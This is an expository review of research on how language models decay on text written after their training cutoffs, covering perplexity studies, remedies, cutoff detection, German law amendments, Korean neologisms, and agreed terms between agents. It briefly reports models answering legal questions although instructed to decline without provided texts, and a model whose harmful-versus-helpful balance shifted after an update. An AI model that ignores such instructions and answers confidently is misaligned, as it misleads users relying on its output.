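People use language models on text written after the training cutoff, when topics may have changed, as they did in the German newspaper. Researchers call the difference in period between the training text and this later text temporal misalignment.

Measuring the effect requires comparing the model with a second one that has learned from newer text. If a single model's perplexity is higher on articles from December than on articles from January, the December articles may be longer or harder to predict. The comparison shows how much of the rise comes from the articles and how much from the first model's age.

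### Equal amounts of text from different dates

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained such pairs of models. The outdated model learned from documents written up to September 2017. The up-to-date model learned from the same amount of text, taken from the newest documents available up to the end of 2019. Both then predicted the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, 1,000 for each month, which the team had kept out of the training data. The models had the same design and 287 million weights each, so they were meant to differ only in the dates of their training text.

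| Text | Perplexity, up-to-date model | Perplexity, outdated model | Increase | Share of up-to-date model's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 2007–2019 | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers, 1986–2019 | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Larger news collection, 1969–2019 | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |

(The two figures of 6.3% in the first row match by coincidence.) The gap was widest where the up-to-date model was trained on the most text from the test period. These percentages therefore measure how much a given amount of recent text helps, not a fixed rate at which models age.

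On all three collections, the outdated model fell further behind over the 24 months of the test, with the steepest losses on names and numbers. The team also trained 11 models on equal amounts of text, with training periods that ended six months apart, the earliest in September 2012. The older a model's training text, the worse it predicted the documents from 2018 and 2019. The pattern was similar for other test years and for German news, where the outdated model's perplexity was 15.2% higher.

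Larger models usually predict text better, so the team also trained an outdated model with 448 million weights. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the smaller outdated model's, but it fell behind at about the same rate. By the end of 2019, the small up-to-date model had a lower perplexity than the larger outdated one.

That test covers a narrow range of sizes, since one model had only about 60% more weights than the other. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) covered a wider range in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, using three sizes of Google's T5 model, the largest with 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of each model on news from a single year and tested them on news from other years. Perplexity rose by about 1.7% in the smallest model and 0.5% in the largest for each year between the fine-tuning text and the test text. But this doesn't settle whether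 size helps, because to save computing power they fine-tuned the larger models with a method that adjusts far fewer numbers, which may have made the copies for different years more alike.

Perplexity matters to a company only if it affects the work a model does, so Lazaridou and colleagues tested two tasks. In the first, models answered 438 questions about officials in 2019, such as who was prime minister of Canada on 8 June, without any text to consult. Models whose training text ended earlier were substantially less accurate. In the second, models were given news articles from 2009 and answered questions about them. A model trained on text through 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text through 2009, because the answers could be copied from the article.

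Flagging "high-risk" cases falls between these two tasks, because the agent has the case in its prompt but must supply the meaning of "high-risk" itself.

### A score for the rate of decay

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, measured decay on eight practical tasks, including predicting a politician's party from a tweet and a star rating from a restaurant review. They always started from the same pretrained model, GPT-2, and varied only the period their labelled fine-tuning examples came from. Their main results therefore concern fine-tuning, the stage of training that a company is most likely to do itself.

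For each test period t, they compared a model fine-tuned on examples from another period, t′, with one fine-tuned on examples from t:

D(t′ → t) = −( S(t′ → t) − S(t → t) ) × sign(t′ − t)

S(t′ → t) is the score on texts from t of the model fine-tuned on examples from t′. For most tasks this is an F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positive cases it finds. The sign is +1 if the fine-tuning examples are newer than the test texts and −1 if they are older. The degradation score is the slope of the straight line that best fits D across the training periods.

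In a made-up example, the test texts come from 2018:

| Year of fine-tuning examples | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on 2018 texts | 66 | 70 | 80 | 74 | 62 |
| D | −14 | −10 | 0 | 6 | 18 |

To get the slope, multiply each D by its distance in years from 2018, add the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

slope = (28 + 10 + 0 + 6 + 36) / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 80 / 10 = 8

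This model loses about 8 points for each year between its examples and the test texts. The losses are signed because a model's examples can be newer or older than the test texts. Without the signs, the losses would be 14, 10, 0, 6 and 18, which form a V, and the best straight line through them would have a slope of only 0.4. The final score for a task is the average slope over all the test periods.

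| Task | Points lost per period |
|---|---|
| Party of a US politician, from a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summary of a news article | 1.38 |
| How a news article frames its subject | 0.98 |
| Whether a name in a tweet is a person, organisation or place | 0.96 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.26 |

A period is one year for the politicians' tweets and the restaurant reviews but two years for the news tasks, and Luu and colleagues sometimes describe the score as a rate per year and sometimes per period. The top and bottom rows are comparable, and the top score is about 30 times the bottom one. The loss for restaurant reviews isn't reliably different from zero. The type of text doesn't determine the rate, since two tasks on tweets scored 7.72 and 0.96.

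The largest reported loss is about 40 points over five years, in identifying politicians' parties from tweets. The model fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on other tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020, roughly what guessing would give. The 2020 tweets were also harder. A model fine-tuned on 2020 examples scored only 78.0 on them, so the old examples account for about 30 of the 43 points lost. The loss was larger in the other direction. The model fine-tuned on 2020 tweets scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, 46 points below the model fine-tuned on 2015 tweets. Replacing an old model with a new one can therefore lower accuracy on old text.

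Some of this loss may have little to do with changes in language. The data had more than twice as many Republican tweets as Democratic ones in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier that had learned to predict "Republican" for unclear tweets would have scored lower even if every politician had kept writing the same way. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the task from changes in the language.

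### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to continue pretraining on recent raw text, which needs no labels. Luu and colleagues tried this before fine-tuning and compared it with collecting new labelled examples. The table gives scores for three tasks on the newest test texts. The old examples come from the earliest period, and the recent ones come from the same period as the test texts.

| Training | Politician's party | Type of scientific term | Conference that published a paper |
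|---|---|---|---|
| Old examples only | 48.4 | 57.2 | 72.0 |
| Old examples, plus pretraining on old text | 47.5 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Old examples, plus pretraining on recent text | 50.8 | 66.8 | 86.0 |
| Recent examples only | 78.0 | 72.5 | 85.0 |

In identifying politicians' parties, recent text added 2.4 points and recent examples added almost 30. For scientific terms, extra pretraining helped a lot, but text from 1980–1999 helped almost as much as text from 2010–2016, so the benefit came from training on more scientific writing. The third task is an exception, because recent text alone recovered the whole loss. That result looks noisy, however, because combining recent text with recent examples gave a score of 79.4, lower than with recent examples alone.

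Luu and colleagues conclude that continued pretraining is no substitute for up-to-date labels, and their results support this for most tasks. A company that fine-tuned an agent on moderators' decisions would probably need new moderator decisions to keep it current.

Another remedy is to let the model go on learning while people use it. In dynamic evaluation, the model reads documents in date order. The program measures how well it predicted each one, then adjusts the weights to make that document more probable:

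θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α ∇ℓ( D(t); θ(t) ), where ℓ = −log p(D(t))

Here θ stands for the weights, D(t) for the current document (not the difference D in the degradation score), and α for the size of the adjustment. The symbol ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss ℓ rises fastest, so the model moves the opposite way. (In the original formula the loss lacks its minus sign, and following it literally would make the model worse.)

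Lazaridou and colleagues tried this on their outdated models. On scientific abstracts, perplexity fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the up-to-date model's 21.38, and the outdated model overtook the up-to-date one after about a week of new abstracts. On the two news collections, the updates closed only about a fifth of the gap to the up-to-date models. Adjusting fewer than 0.1% of the weights worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them, so the method can need little compute.

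The updated models also got worse at predicting text from before 2018, and the older the text, the worse they did. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Nylund and colleagues tried to update models by arithmetic, without further training. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on text from one period and subtracted the original weights:

τ(t) = θ(t) − θ(pretrained)

If a weight was 0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.53 after, its entry in the time vector τ is 0.03. Like word vectors, time vectors can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them. Vectors for distant years were less similar than vectors for neighbouring years, and models with less similar vectors tended to perform worse on each other's text. The correlations between vector similarity and this drop in performance were about 0.63 to 0.87 in absolute value.

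This method can estimate a model for a year with no data. The team averaged the vectors for 2015 and 2020 and added the result to the pretrained weights. On politicians' parties in the years between, the averaged model scored 77.7, compared with 68.9 for the 2015 model, 69.7 for the 2020 model and 83.4 for a model fine-tuned on the right year. The gains on news text and summaries were much smaller.

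Reaching a later year is harder. The formula starts from a classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples from an old year j, and adds the difference between two models fine-tuned on raw text:

τ(k) ≈ α₁ τ(j) + α₂ τ_text(k) − α₃ τ_text(j)

where k is the new year and the α values control how much each part counts. The updated models usually beat the originals, and by more as the years got further apart. But for each target year the team reported the best of 324 combinations of α values, judged on data from that year. A company would need recent labels to make the same choice, and the point of the method is to avoid needing them. On many tasks, multiplying the old vector by a constant also improved results, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with dates.

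The team also tried to make one model that works for every year by averaging all the time vectors. On the task about politicians' parties, this model scored 60.8, below the 71.0 of the best single-year model. A more selective average reached 72.0. Ordinary training on all the years together worked best of the methods they tried, reaching 78.5, but it also took the most computing.

### Model-written questions about new research

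These early experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, tested eight commercial and openly released models without web search, two each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They were studying contamination, in which test questions or their sources leak into a model's training data and the model scores well by repeating what it has memorised. Many researchers treat a drop in accuracy after the training cutoff as a sign of contamination.

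The team collected mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and had OpenAI's o4-mini turn their results into 1,643 questions, each needing more than five steps of reasoning. Models scored an average of 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers published after their training cutoffs, though they would have been expected to score lower if they depended on having read the papers. In physics, all eight models did better on the later papers, by 0.4 to 5.9 points.

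The researchers suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. If so, this could hide a small decay. The comparison across the cutoff also lacks the safeguard of the 2021 design, which tested an outdated and an up-to-date model on the same months. The reported p-value of 0.010 assumes that the eight models' results in two subjects are 16 independent observations, but the models answered the same questions. The data rule out a large loss, but they don't show that models do better on questions further from their cutoffs.

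Models did lose accuracy on a different kind of question drawn from the same papers. In this cloze test, the team removed five important terms from each abstract and asked models to fill them in. They tried three of the eight models, and accuracy fell after the cutoff for all three, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout. Three other models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points on abstracts from an earlier benchmark. These losses are small, and the team reports no significance test for the first three. Llama 4 Scout did slightly better after its cutoff on one of the two measures of word overlap.

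The team found the same contrast in two other tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on programming problems published after their training cutoffs, but the drop was no longer clear after o4-mini reworded the problems without changing the solutions. For multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia, rewording only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

To find out why, the researchers used OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, and estimated how strongly each training document influenced an answer. They mixed 40 papers that the model had trained on with thousands of other documents. The source paper had the most influence 77.5% of the time for cloze questions and 17.5% of the time for questions that o4-mini had written. Forty papers is a small sample, but the difference is large and fits the idea that cloze questions partly test memory of the original wording.

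Perplexity measures how well a model predicts exact words. The early results from Lazaridou and colleagues may therefore partly reflect the advantage that up-to-date models get from having read other articles about the same events. An outdated model lacks that advantage but can still reason as well as before.

### Declared and detected cutoffs

Researchers need to know a model's training cutoff before they can count time from it. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the cutoff by questioning the model. They wrote 1,713 questions about events reported between 2021 and 2025, such as when an actor died, and had people check that nobody could have known the answers in advance. Another model graded each of the tested model's answers from 0 to 2.

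The scores, arranged by date, should drop where a model's training data end. A program looks for the drop by dividing the series into segments, each with its own average, so as to minimise

total misfit within the segments + penalty × number of breaks

If the scores are 1.7, 1.7, 0.2, 0.2, a single average fits them badly. A break in the middle removes the misfit, and the program keeps the break if the improvement is larger than the penalty for adding it. The number of breaks isn't fixed, so the program can find more than one cutoff in a model.

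| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gave | Detected breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | January 2023, March 2024 |
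| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on questions about events before February 2023, 0.93 on those from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it on a full corpus up to early 2023 and a smaller selection of later text. For GPT-OSS-120B, the detected break came ten months before the training cutoff given by its developer. Asking the models for their cutoff dates was even less reliable, and GPT-OSS-120B gave a date about two years before its detected break.

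At least 11 models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had their first break in the same eight days of February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have changed their training at the same point, which weakens the explanation from training phases. The questions may have become harder from that month, or the web text that many developers share may have become scarcer. Each model's final break is better evidence of its training cutoff, because the date differs from model to model.

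After their final breaks, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions and GPT-OSS-120B only 32%. Both lacked the relevant knowledge, but GPT-OSS-120B kept answering, mostly incorrectly. Refusals also complicate detection, because a model may decline questions about recent events that its training data covered.

Zhang and colleagues may have found no drop on questions about new papers partly because they used the developers' cutoff dates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Judging by the detected dates, they counted as "before the cutoff" five to seven months for which the models may have had little text, which would shrink any drop. But the detected and assumed dates agree for DeepSeek's R1-0528, and it still improved by 4.4 points in physics.

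### Laws that change after the cutoff

A rule that keeps its name and section number while its content changes is harder for an agent than the new facts tested by news questions. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) builds a test from amendments to German statutes. Until the end of 2024, a tenant's objection to an eviction notice had to be in writing and signed by hand. Since January 2025, an email has been enough. In one question, a tenant objects by email in February 2025, and a model that still applies the old rule will wrongly call the objection invalid.

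The team had a model write such questions, and legal experts kept 115 whose answers depend on an amendment made after November 2024. The team then tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data end before those amendments. A third model judged the answers, and in a sample its judgments agreed well with a legal expert's.

| Help available | ChatGPT-5.1, correct outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7, correct outcome |
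|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Retrieval limited to law in force on the date of the case | 83% | 83–87% |

Many of these questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of them right. Without any legal texts, both models did worse than that, and neither gave a single answer with fully correct reasoning. The instructions told them to rely only on the texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, so they should have declined every question. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

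The figures describe a worst case because the team kept only questions whose answer an amendment had changed. The figures therefore can't be converted into a yearly rate of decay the way Luu and colleagues' scores can, and the cases that a change affects may be a small share of all cases.

Web search helped less than one might expect, especially for ChatGPT-5.1. The models could choose whether to search, and a model that can produce the old rule from memory may not look for a new one. In the third condition, a program handled the search instead. It read the date of the case from the question, discarded every version of the law that was not in force then, and gave the model the remaining passages that seemed relevant.

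Searching also caused errors in the opposite direction. The team wrote another 197 questions about older cases, to which the old version of a law applies, and gave them to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. In one, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty, which became legal for drink-driving cases only that August. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The difference was not significant in any other condition. Prior and colleagues think that search results favour the current text of a law, whatever date the question is about. In a further test, their own system also became substantially less accurate when they removed its date filter.

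## How much of that degradation is a change in word meaning

A change in word meaning is only one of at least five reasons a language model can do worse on later text.

- New facts and names. Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017, just after the training text of Lazaridou and colleagues' outdated model ended.
- New words. Nobody wrote "COVID-19" before the pandemic.
- New senses of old words. "Rag" meant a piece of cloth until AI engineers began to use it for retrieval-augmented generation.
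- A new mix of topics. In an election year, newspapers print more about polls and candidates. The words keep their meanings but turn up in different proportions.
- New shares of the correct answers. In the politicians' tweets that Luu and colleagues collected, most authors were Republicans in 2015 and most were Democrats by 2020.

The German eviction rule belongs with the new facts, because "objection" still means what it meant before the amendment.

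The causes overlap, which is partly why researchers have struggled to say how much each contributes. In 2020, for example, "quarantine" became far more common, appeared in text about a new subject and gained new neighbouring words, all at once.

### The words that an outdated model predicts badly

Lazaridou and colleagues sorted the words in their test documents by part of speech and compared the outdated model with the up-to-date one on each group. The gap between the models grew fastest for proper nouns and numbers. The outdated model did badly on political names such as "Bolsonaro", "Pompeo" and "Khashoggi", which became much more prominent in 2018 and 2019. The gap for common nouns grew more slowly, but they are the most frequent part of speech, so they drove the overall trend. The outdated model also fell behind faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle.

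A change in word meaning would show up in common nouns, but so would a change in topics. If a model predicts "tariff" badly in 2019, that may just be because journalists were writing about tariffs more often.

The team also looked at new or suddenly popular words, which they defined as words that occurred at least 50 times in the test documents and were either missing from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The 287 words that qualified had 87,636 mentions and included "Ardern" and "Novichok", the nerve agent used against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018. The outdated model's perplexity on these words was about 110, compared with 22 for all words.

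That sounds like a large part of the problem, but the words are rare. The test set had 24,000 documents of about 551 words each, or roughly 13 million words, so these mentions make up about 0.66% of it. Perplexity is based on an average of logarithms, so the extra difficulty of these words adds

0.0066 × (ln 110 − ln 22) ≈ 0.011

to the logarithm of the outdated model's perplexity. The whole gap between the outdated and the up-to-date model is

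ln(22.45 / 21.11) ≈ 0.062

If these words were no harder than average for the up-to-date model to predict, they would account for about a sixth of the gap. Their true share is probably smaller, because many are names, which are hard for any model to predict. Most of the gap must therefore come from words that were already fairly common in the old text, or from new words too rare to be on the list.

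Letting the outdated model keep learning from each document in turn helped most with new words. It cut perplexity by 40%, to 66, on the 287 words, but by only about 1% on all words. The team also tried to capture changes in word meaning by updating only the embedding layer, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Across the three collections, this gave between a fifth and a half of the improvement from updating every weight. Updating 198,000 weights spread through the other layers worked better on all three collections than updating the 52 million in the embedding layer.

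If out-of-date word vectors were the main problem, refreshing them should have helped more. This is weak evidence, though, because a model's later layers also help determine how it interprets a word in context.

### When the correct answers change

A small calculation shows how the reversal in party shares could mislead a classifier. Take a made-up phrase that Democrats use 1.5 times as often as Republicans. The odds that a tweet containing it comes from a Democrat are

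odds = (Democratic tweets / Republican tweets) × 1.5

With two Republican tweets for every Democratic one, as in 2015, the odds that a tweet containing the phrase is Democratic are 0.75, so "Republican" is the better guess. With two Democratic tweets for every Republican one, as in 2020, the odds are 3 and "Democrat" is the better guess, even though neither party has changed how it uses the phrase.

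Luu and colleagues found that the shares of answers changed noticeably in three of their eight tasks. These tasks were identifying a politician's party, how a news article frames its subject, and which conference published a paper. But such a change doesn't reliably come with a large loss of accuracy. The framing classifier lost little accuracy over time, while the one that identified an article's publisher lost far more, even though the team had included equal numbers of articles from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* in every period. The publisher classifier's loss must come from changes in what the three outlets wrote about or how they wrote.

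### Training on words whose use has changed

Two studies from 2022 connect the degradation of language models to measures of semantic change. In *Improving Temporal Generalization of Pre-trained Language Models with Lexical Semantic Change*, Su, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked whether models do worse on later text because some words have changed meaning, and whether extra training on those words helps.

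To find the words, they used a program to extract keywords from the texts of each period. BERT then computed a vector for every occurrence of each keyword, and a clustering algorithm grouped occurrences with similar uses. They compared the shares of these groups between periods using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure Card applied to replacement words. A higher score meant that a word's use had changed more.

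They then hid 15% of the words in scientific abstracts from 2017, 2019 and 2021 and had an older BERT model predict them. Perplexity was much higher when they hid the words with high change scores than when they hid random words, frequent words or words that the keyword program rated as important. Perplexity rose over time for all four kinds of word. The team concluded that changed words contribute much more to the decay than other words do. But they had no up-to-date BERT for comparison, so some of these words may have been hard to predict even for a current model.

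In the second experiment, Su's team continued training BERT on text from the test period. BERT normally learns by predicting randomly hidden words, but the team first hid the words whose meanings had changed and added random ones only if more were needed. They then fine-tuned the model on older labelled examples and tested it on newer ones.

| Task | Random words hidden | Changed words hidden first | Gain in F1 |
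|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying scientific abstracts | 84.38 | 86.29 | 1.91 |
| Party of a US politician, from a tweet | 69.50 | 70.55 | 1.05 |
| Classifying political posts on Reddit | 39.96 | 41.65 | 1.69 |
| Finding names in text | 81.36 | 82.18 | 0.82 |

With RoBERTa in place of BERT, the gain on abstracts was less than half a point.

The gains are fairly consistent, but they probably do not come from learning new meanings. About 72% of the 1,000 candidate words the researchers checked had a change score of practically zero. They concluded that the improvement came mainly from a few keywords, which they described as topic words and newly emerging words. They also acknowledged that the program selected some names and numbers whose meaning had not changed.

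Two of their other results support the same conclusion. In one, they continued BERT's training on text from the same year as the old labelled examples, so the text contained no later uses of any word. Hiding the changed words first still raised the average score by about one point, more than half of the gain from recent text. In the other, they separated test abstracts with any of the 100 most changed words from those without. Averaged over the four sets of training examples in their table, the gain was about 1.6 points for both groups, although Su and colleagues describe it as larger for the first.

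A simpler explanation is that the method gives a model more practice on informative words. BERT learns more about a subject from guessing a missing technical term than from guessing a missing "the", whatever the date of the text.

### Word vectors as a warning of decay

In *Semantic Shift Stability*, Ishihara, Takahashi and Shirai (2022) tried to predict when a language model will decay. Two of the three worked at Nikkei, the Japanese newspaper company, and training their largest model on the company's news took 39 hours and cost $1,278. Training word2vec on a year of the same news took about 20 minutes on a laptop. If changes in the word vectors show when a language model is about to get worse, a company could wait for those changes before paying to train a new one.

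They trained word2vec on each year's articles, aligned the vectors of neighbouring years and averaged the stability of all the words the two years shared. They took the method from the study of COVID-19 tweets, and its printed formula has the same weakness here. The formula would make every average exactly 1, but the published averages lie between 0.961 and 0.988, so the program probably did something slightly different.

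Stability was lowest in 2012, 2016 and 2020 in the Japanese news, and in 2016 and 2020 in a collection of English news. The team compared these dips with the perplexity of 12 RoBERTa models, the first trained on Japanese news from 2010 only and each later one on one more year of it. Almost every model trained only on news from before 2016 did worst on 2016 articles. For example, compared with its perplexity on 2013 articles, the perplexity of the model trained on news up to 2013 was 8.6 points higher on articles from 2014, 4.9 higher on 2015, 13.7 higher on 2016 and 5.4 higher on 2017.

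The correlation between stability and the yearly rise in perplexity was −0.78 for the oldest model, so perplexity rose more in less stable years. The correlation was weaker for later models, and only −0.04 for one that could be tested on just three subsequent years. The researchers also used the word vectors to sort articles from 2021 by genre or source, and checked whether vectors from unstable years brought larger improvements. The correlations between stability and improvement were −0.89 for English news and −0.49 for Japanese. Each is based on only nine yearly values, so the Japanese result could easily have arisen by chance.

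The dips seem to be real signs of trouble, but the words behind them don't suggest changes in meaning. Ishihara and colleagues listed "donald" and "trump" among the least stable words for 2016, and "new coronavirus" and "infection" among those for 2020. The news had changed, but "Trump" still referred to the same man, just as "Torres" did on the football forum.

The same study directly compares the effects of ageing word vectors and ageing labelled examples on the genre test. In one version, the team trained the classifier on articles from 2021 and varied only the year of the word vectors. On Japanese news, it scored 0.80 with vectors from 2011 and 0.83 with vectors from 2020. In the other version, the training examples were as old as the vectors, and the classifier scored 0.19 with examples from 2011 and 0.54 with examples from 2020. Old vectors therefore lowered the score much less than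 old examples did.

The researchers don't explain the size of that second loss. The scores jump up and down from year to year, which a gradual drift in word meaning is unlikely to cause. The newspaper may instead have changed how it assigned articles to genres or how many it published in each. On English news the pattern was the same but milder. A change at the newspaper would also fit Luu and colleagues' finding that recent labelled examples usually help much more than recent raw text.

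### What a model can recover from context

A model can predict a word it didn't learn in training. Lazaridou and colleagues measured how well their outdated model predicted the 287 emerging words the first and second time each appeared in a document.

| Mention of the new word | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| First | 695 |
| Second, with the first still in the model's memory | 76 |
| Second, with the first no longer in memory | 2,719 |

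A new word became about nine times as probable after one earlier mention that was still in the model's memory. The researchers attribute this to the model copying the word from the earlier text. When the first mention was too far back to be in memory, the second was even harder to predict than the first, perhaps because a word that returns only after a long gap is marginal to the article.

Copying "Novichok" doesn't require knowing that it is a poison. To test understanding, researchers have to ask what new words mean. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, collected 4,271 Korean neologisms, or newly coined words and phrases, and estimated when each first appeared. They then tested 21 models, with training cutoffs from 2021 to 2026, on words from before and after each model's own cutoff. These are the averages for the 13 proprietary models, which include versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini:

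| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define the word, given only the word | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define the word, given one sentence that uses it | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the right word for a gap in a sentence, from four | 91.1% | 83.3% |

For words from after the cutoff, one sentence raised the share of correct definitions by about 20 points, though more than two thirds were still wrong or incomplete. The models could also define only about a third of the words from before their cutoffs. A new word is usually rare at first, so a model may see too few examples of it even if its training text is recent enough. Each of five models examined more closely could define only 13% to 30% of the words that appeared in the year of its cutoff.

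When a model couldn't define a word by itself, it still filled the gap correctly 85.9% of the time. A model can sometimes find the right word by ruling out the three others, so high gap-filling scores don't show that the models understood the words.

The score also depends on how similar the answer choices are. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a gap-filling test on 1,785 Korean neologisms from news articles of 2020 to 2024, with some wrong answers chosen to be close in meaning or form to the right one. The average score was 47%, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 66%. When the models were wrong, they mostly chose one of the similar words, so they usually recognised the subject but not the exact term. Several of the models were small, which also lowered the average.

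In KoNeoBench, too, models defined words better when they also saw an example sentence. Their average score, marked out of 10 by a Gemini model, rose from 5.93 to 7.18. Scores fell steadily for more recent words when the models saw no example, and the fall was smaller when they did. Gemini's marks are only approximate. A lexicographer who marked 250 of GPT-5.4's definitions tended to be slightly stricter, and the correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.71.

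How well a model can work out a word's meaning also depends on how the word was formed. One Korean phrase for economically inactive young people combines "rested" and "youth", which strongly hint at its meaning. The slang word for a sudden awkward silence, *gapbunssa*, keeps one syllable from each of three words, so a reader who doesn't know those words has few clues to its meaning. Kim and colleagues found that an example sentence added 13 points for official and institutional vocabulary, much of which is descriptive phrases, and 20 to 21 points for the other two kinds.

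These tests follow NEO-BENCH, which Jonathan Zheng, Alan Ritter and Wei Xu published in 2024. According to Kim and colleagues, it has 2,505 English neologisms and tests perplexity, gap-filling, definition and translation. NEO-BENCH does not split its results by model cutoff, which makes it harder to tell words a model missed because of its age from words it never learned well.

### Old words with new senses

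A model may misread a new use of "rag" as a piece of cloth because it has already learned that meaning, whereas a word it has never seen, such as *gapbunssa*, has no earlier meaning to cause this mistake. *Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (Fedorova, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can define a new sense of an existing word from sentences that use it. A sense counted as new if it occurred in later texts but was missing from a dictionary of the earlier period. The team fine-tuned three open models on dictionary definitions and tested them in Finnish, Russian and German.

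The models' definitions scored higher than the best generated definitions from an earlier competition, some of which came from GPT-3.5. But when the researchers read samples of about 30 definitions in each language, they found many that were false, too broad, too narrow or about the wrong sense. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, made these errors in 38% of the Russian definitions, 54% of the German ones and 73% of the Finnish ones.

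One such error involved the German verb *abbauen*, which can mean to reduce something or to dismantle something, such as a market stall. For sentences with the second sense, the smallest model wrote "to reduce something, to cut down", which is a correct definition of the word but the wrong one for those sentences. The largest model got both senses right, and current commercial models, which are far more capable, would probably do better still. The test also doesn't measure decay after a training cutoff, because the new senses were new compared with an old dictionary, not with the model's training text.

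Kim and colleagues asked proprietary models how a neologism had been formed, for example by abbreviation or by joining two words, then asked again after supplying its correct definition. The definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for words from after a model's cutoff, but by only 3.3 points for words from before it. They infer that a model keeps using its existing analysis of a familiar word even when given better information.

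That finding is about how words are formed. If it also held for their meanings, an example sentence would help a model less with "rag" than with a completely new word. Neither Korean benchmark can test this. Both teams left out new senses of old words because the first use of a new sense is hard to date.

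## What the findings imply for a term agreed between AI agents

Two agents that have agreed on a term only need to apply it to the same cases as each other. This is a narrower problem than understanding English, which an agent misunderstands if it reads "rag" as a piece of cloth in a report about software.

The laws of semantic change are a poor guide to how a term agreed between AI agents will change. They describe average usage across whole populations over decades, which changes gradually because people keep learning from each other. Hamilton and colleagues explain the law of conformity partly by speakers' resistance to odd uses of common words. Such resistance doesn't change the weights of a deployed agent. The agent's reading of "high-risk" may vary randomly or with its prompt, but it otherwise stays fixed until someone updates the model, and then it can shift in one step.

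Anthropic released five versions of its Claude Opus model between February and September 2026 (Guo, 2026, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*). Older models can also become unavailable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 12 models on an Amazon service to grade school essays. In 2026, as the study moved from Portuguese essays to English ones, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped responding because the provider had restricted it as "legacy". A company whose agent ran on Sonnet 4 on that service would have had to switch to another model, whether or not anybody had tested the new one on the agreed terms.

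### Three gaps

Two agents can run on models with different training cutoffs. If one model's training data end in early 2023 and the other's in 2025, only the second will have seen much web text that uses "rag" for retrieval-augmented generation. This gap exists from the day the agents agree on the term, so testing both on the same cases can reveal it then. The gap stays about the same size if neither model changes, and a definition in the prompt may narrow it.

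Replacing one agent's model creates a different gap between the agents. The instruction's wording and the other agent stay the same, but the new model has a new training cutoff, new fine-tuning and often a new system prompt. The operator may not notice the replacement. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes cases where a provider keeps a model but changes how it delivers it from cases where the provider shuts the model down, replaces it or redirects requests to another. After either kind of change, an old test result may no longer describe the model in use, and the operator can't tell this from the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a model name that the provider can point at updated versions. By the second test, the balance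 between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The problem is harder when the agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems in which several organisations share rules but none can control the others' agents. A bank can test its own new model before using it, but it can't stop a payment company from replacing the model that the company's agent uses, and it may not find out unless their contract requires notice.

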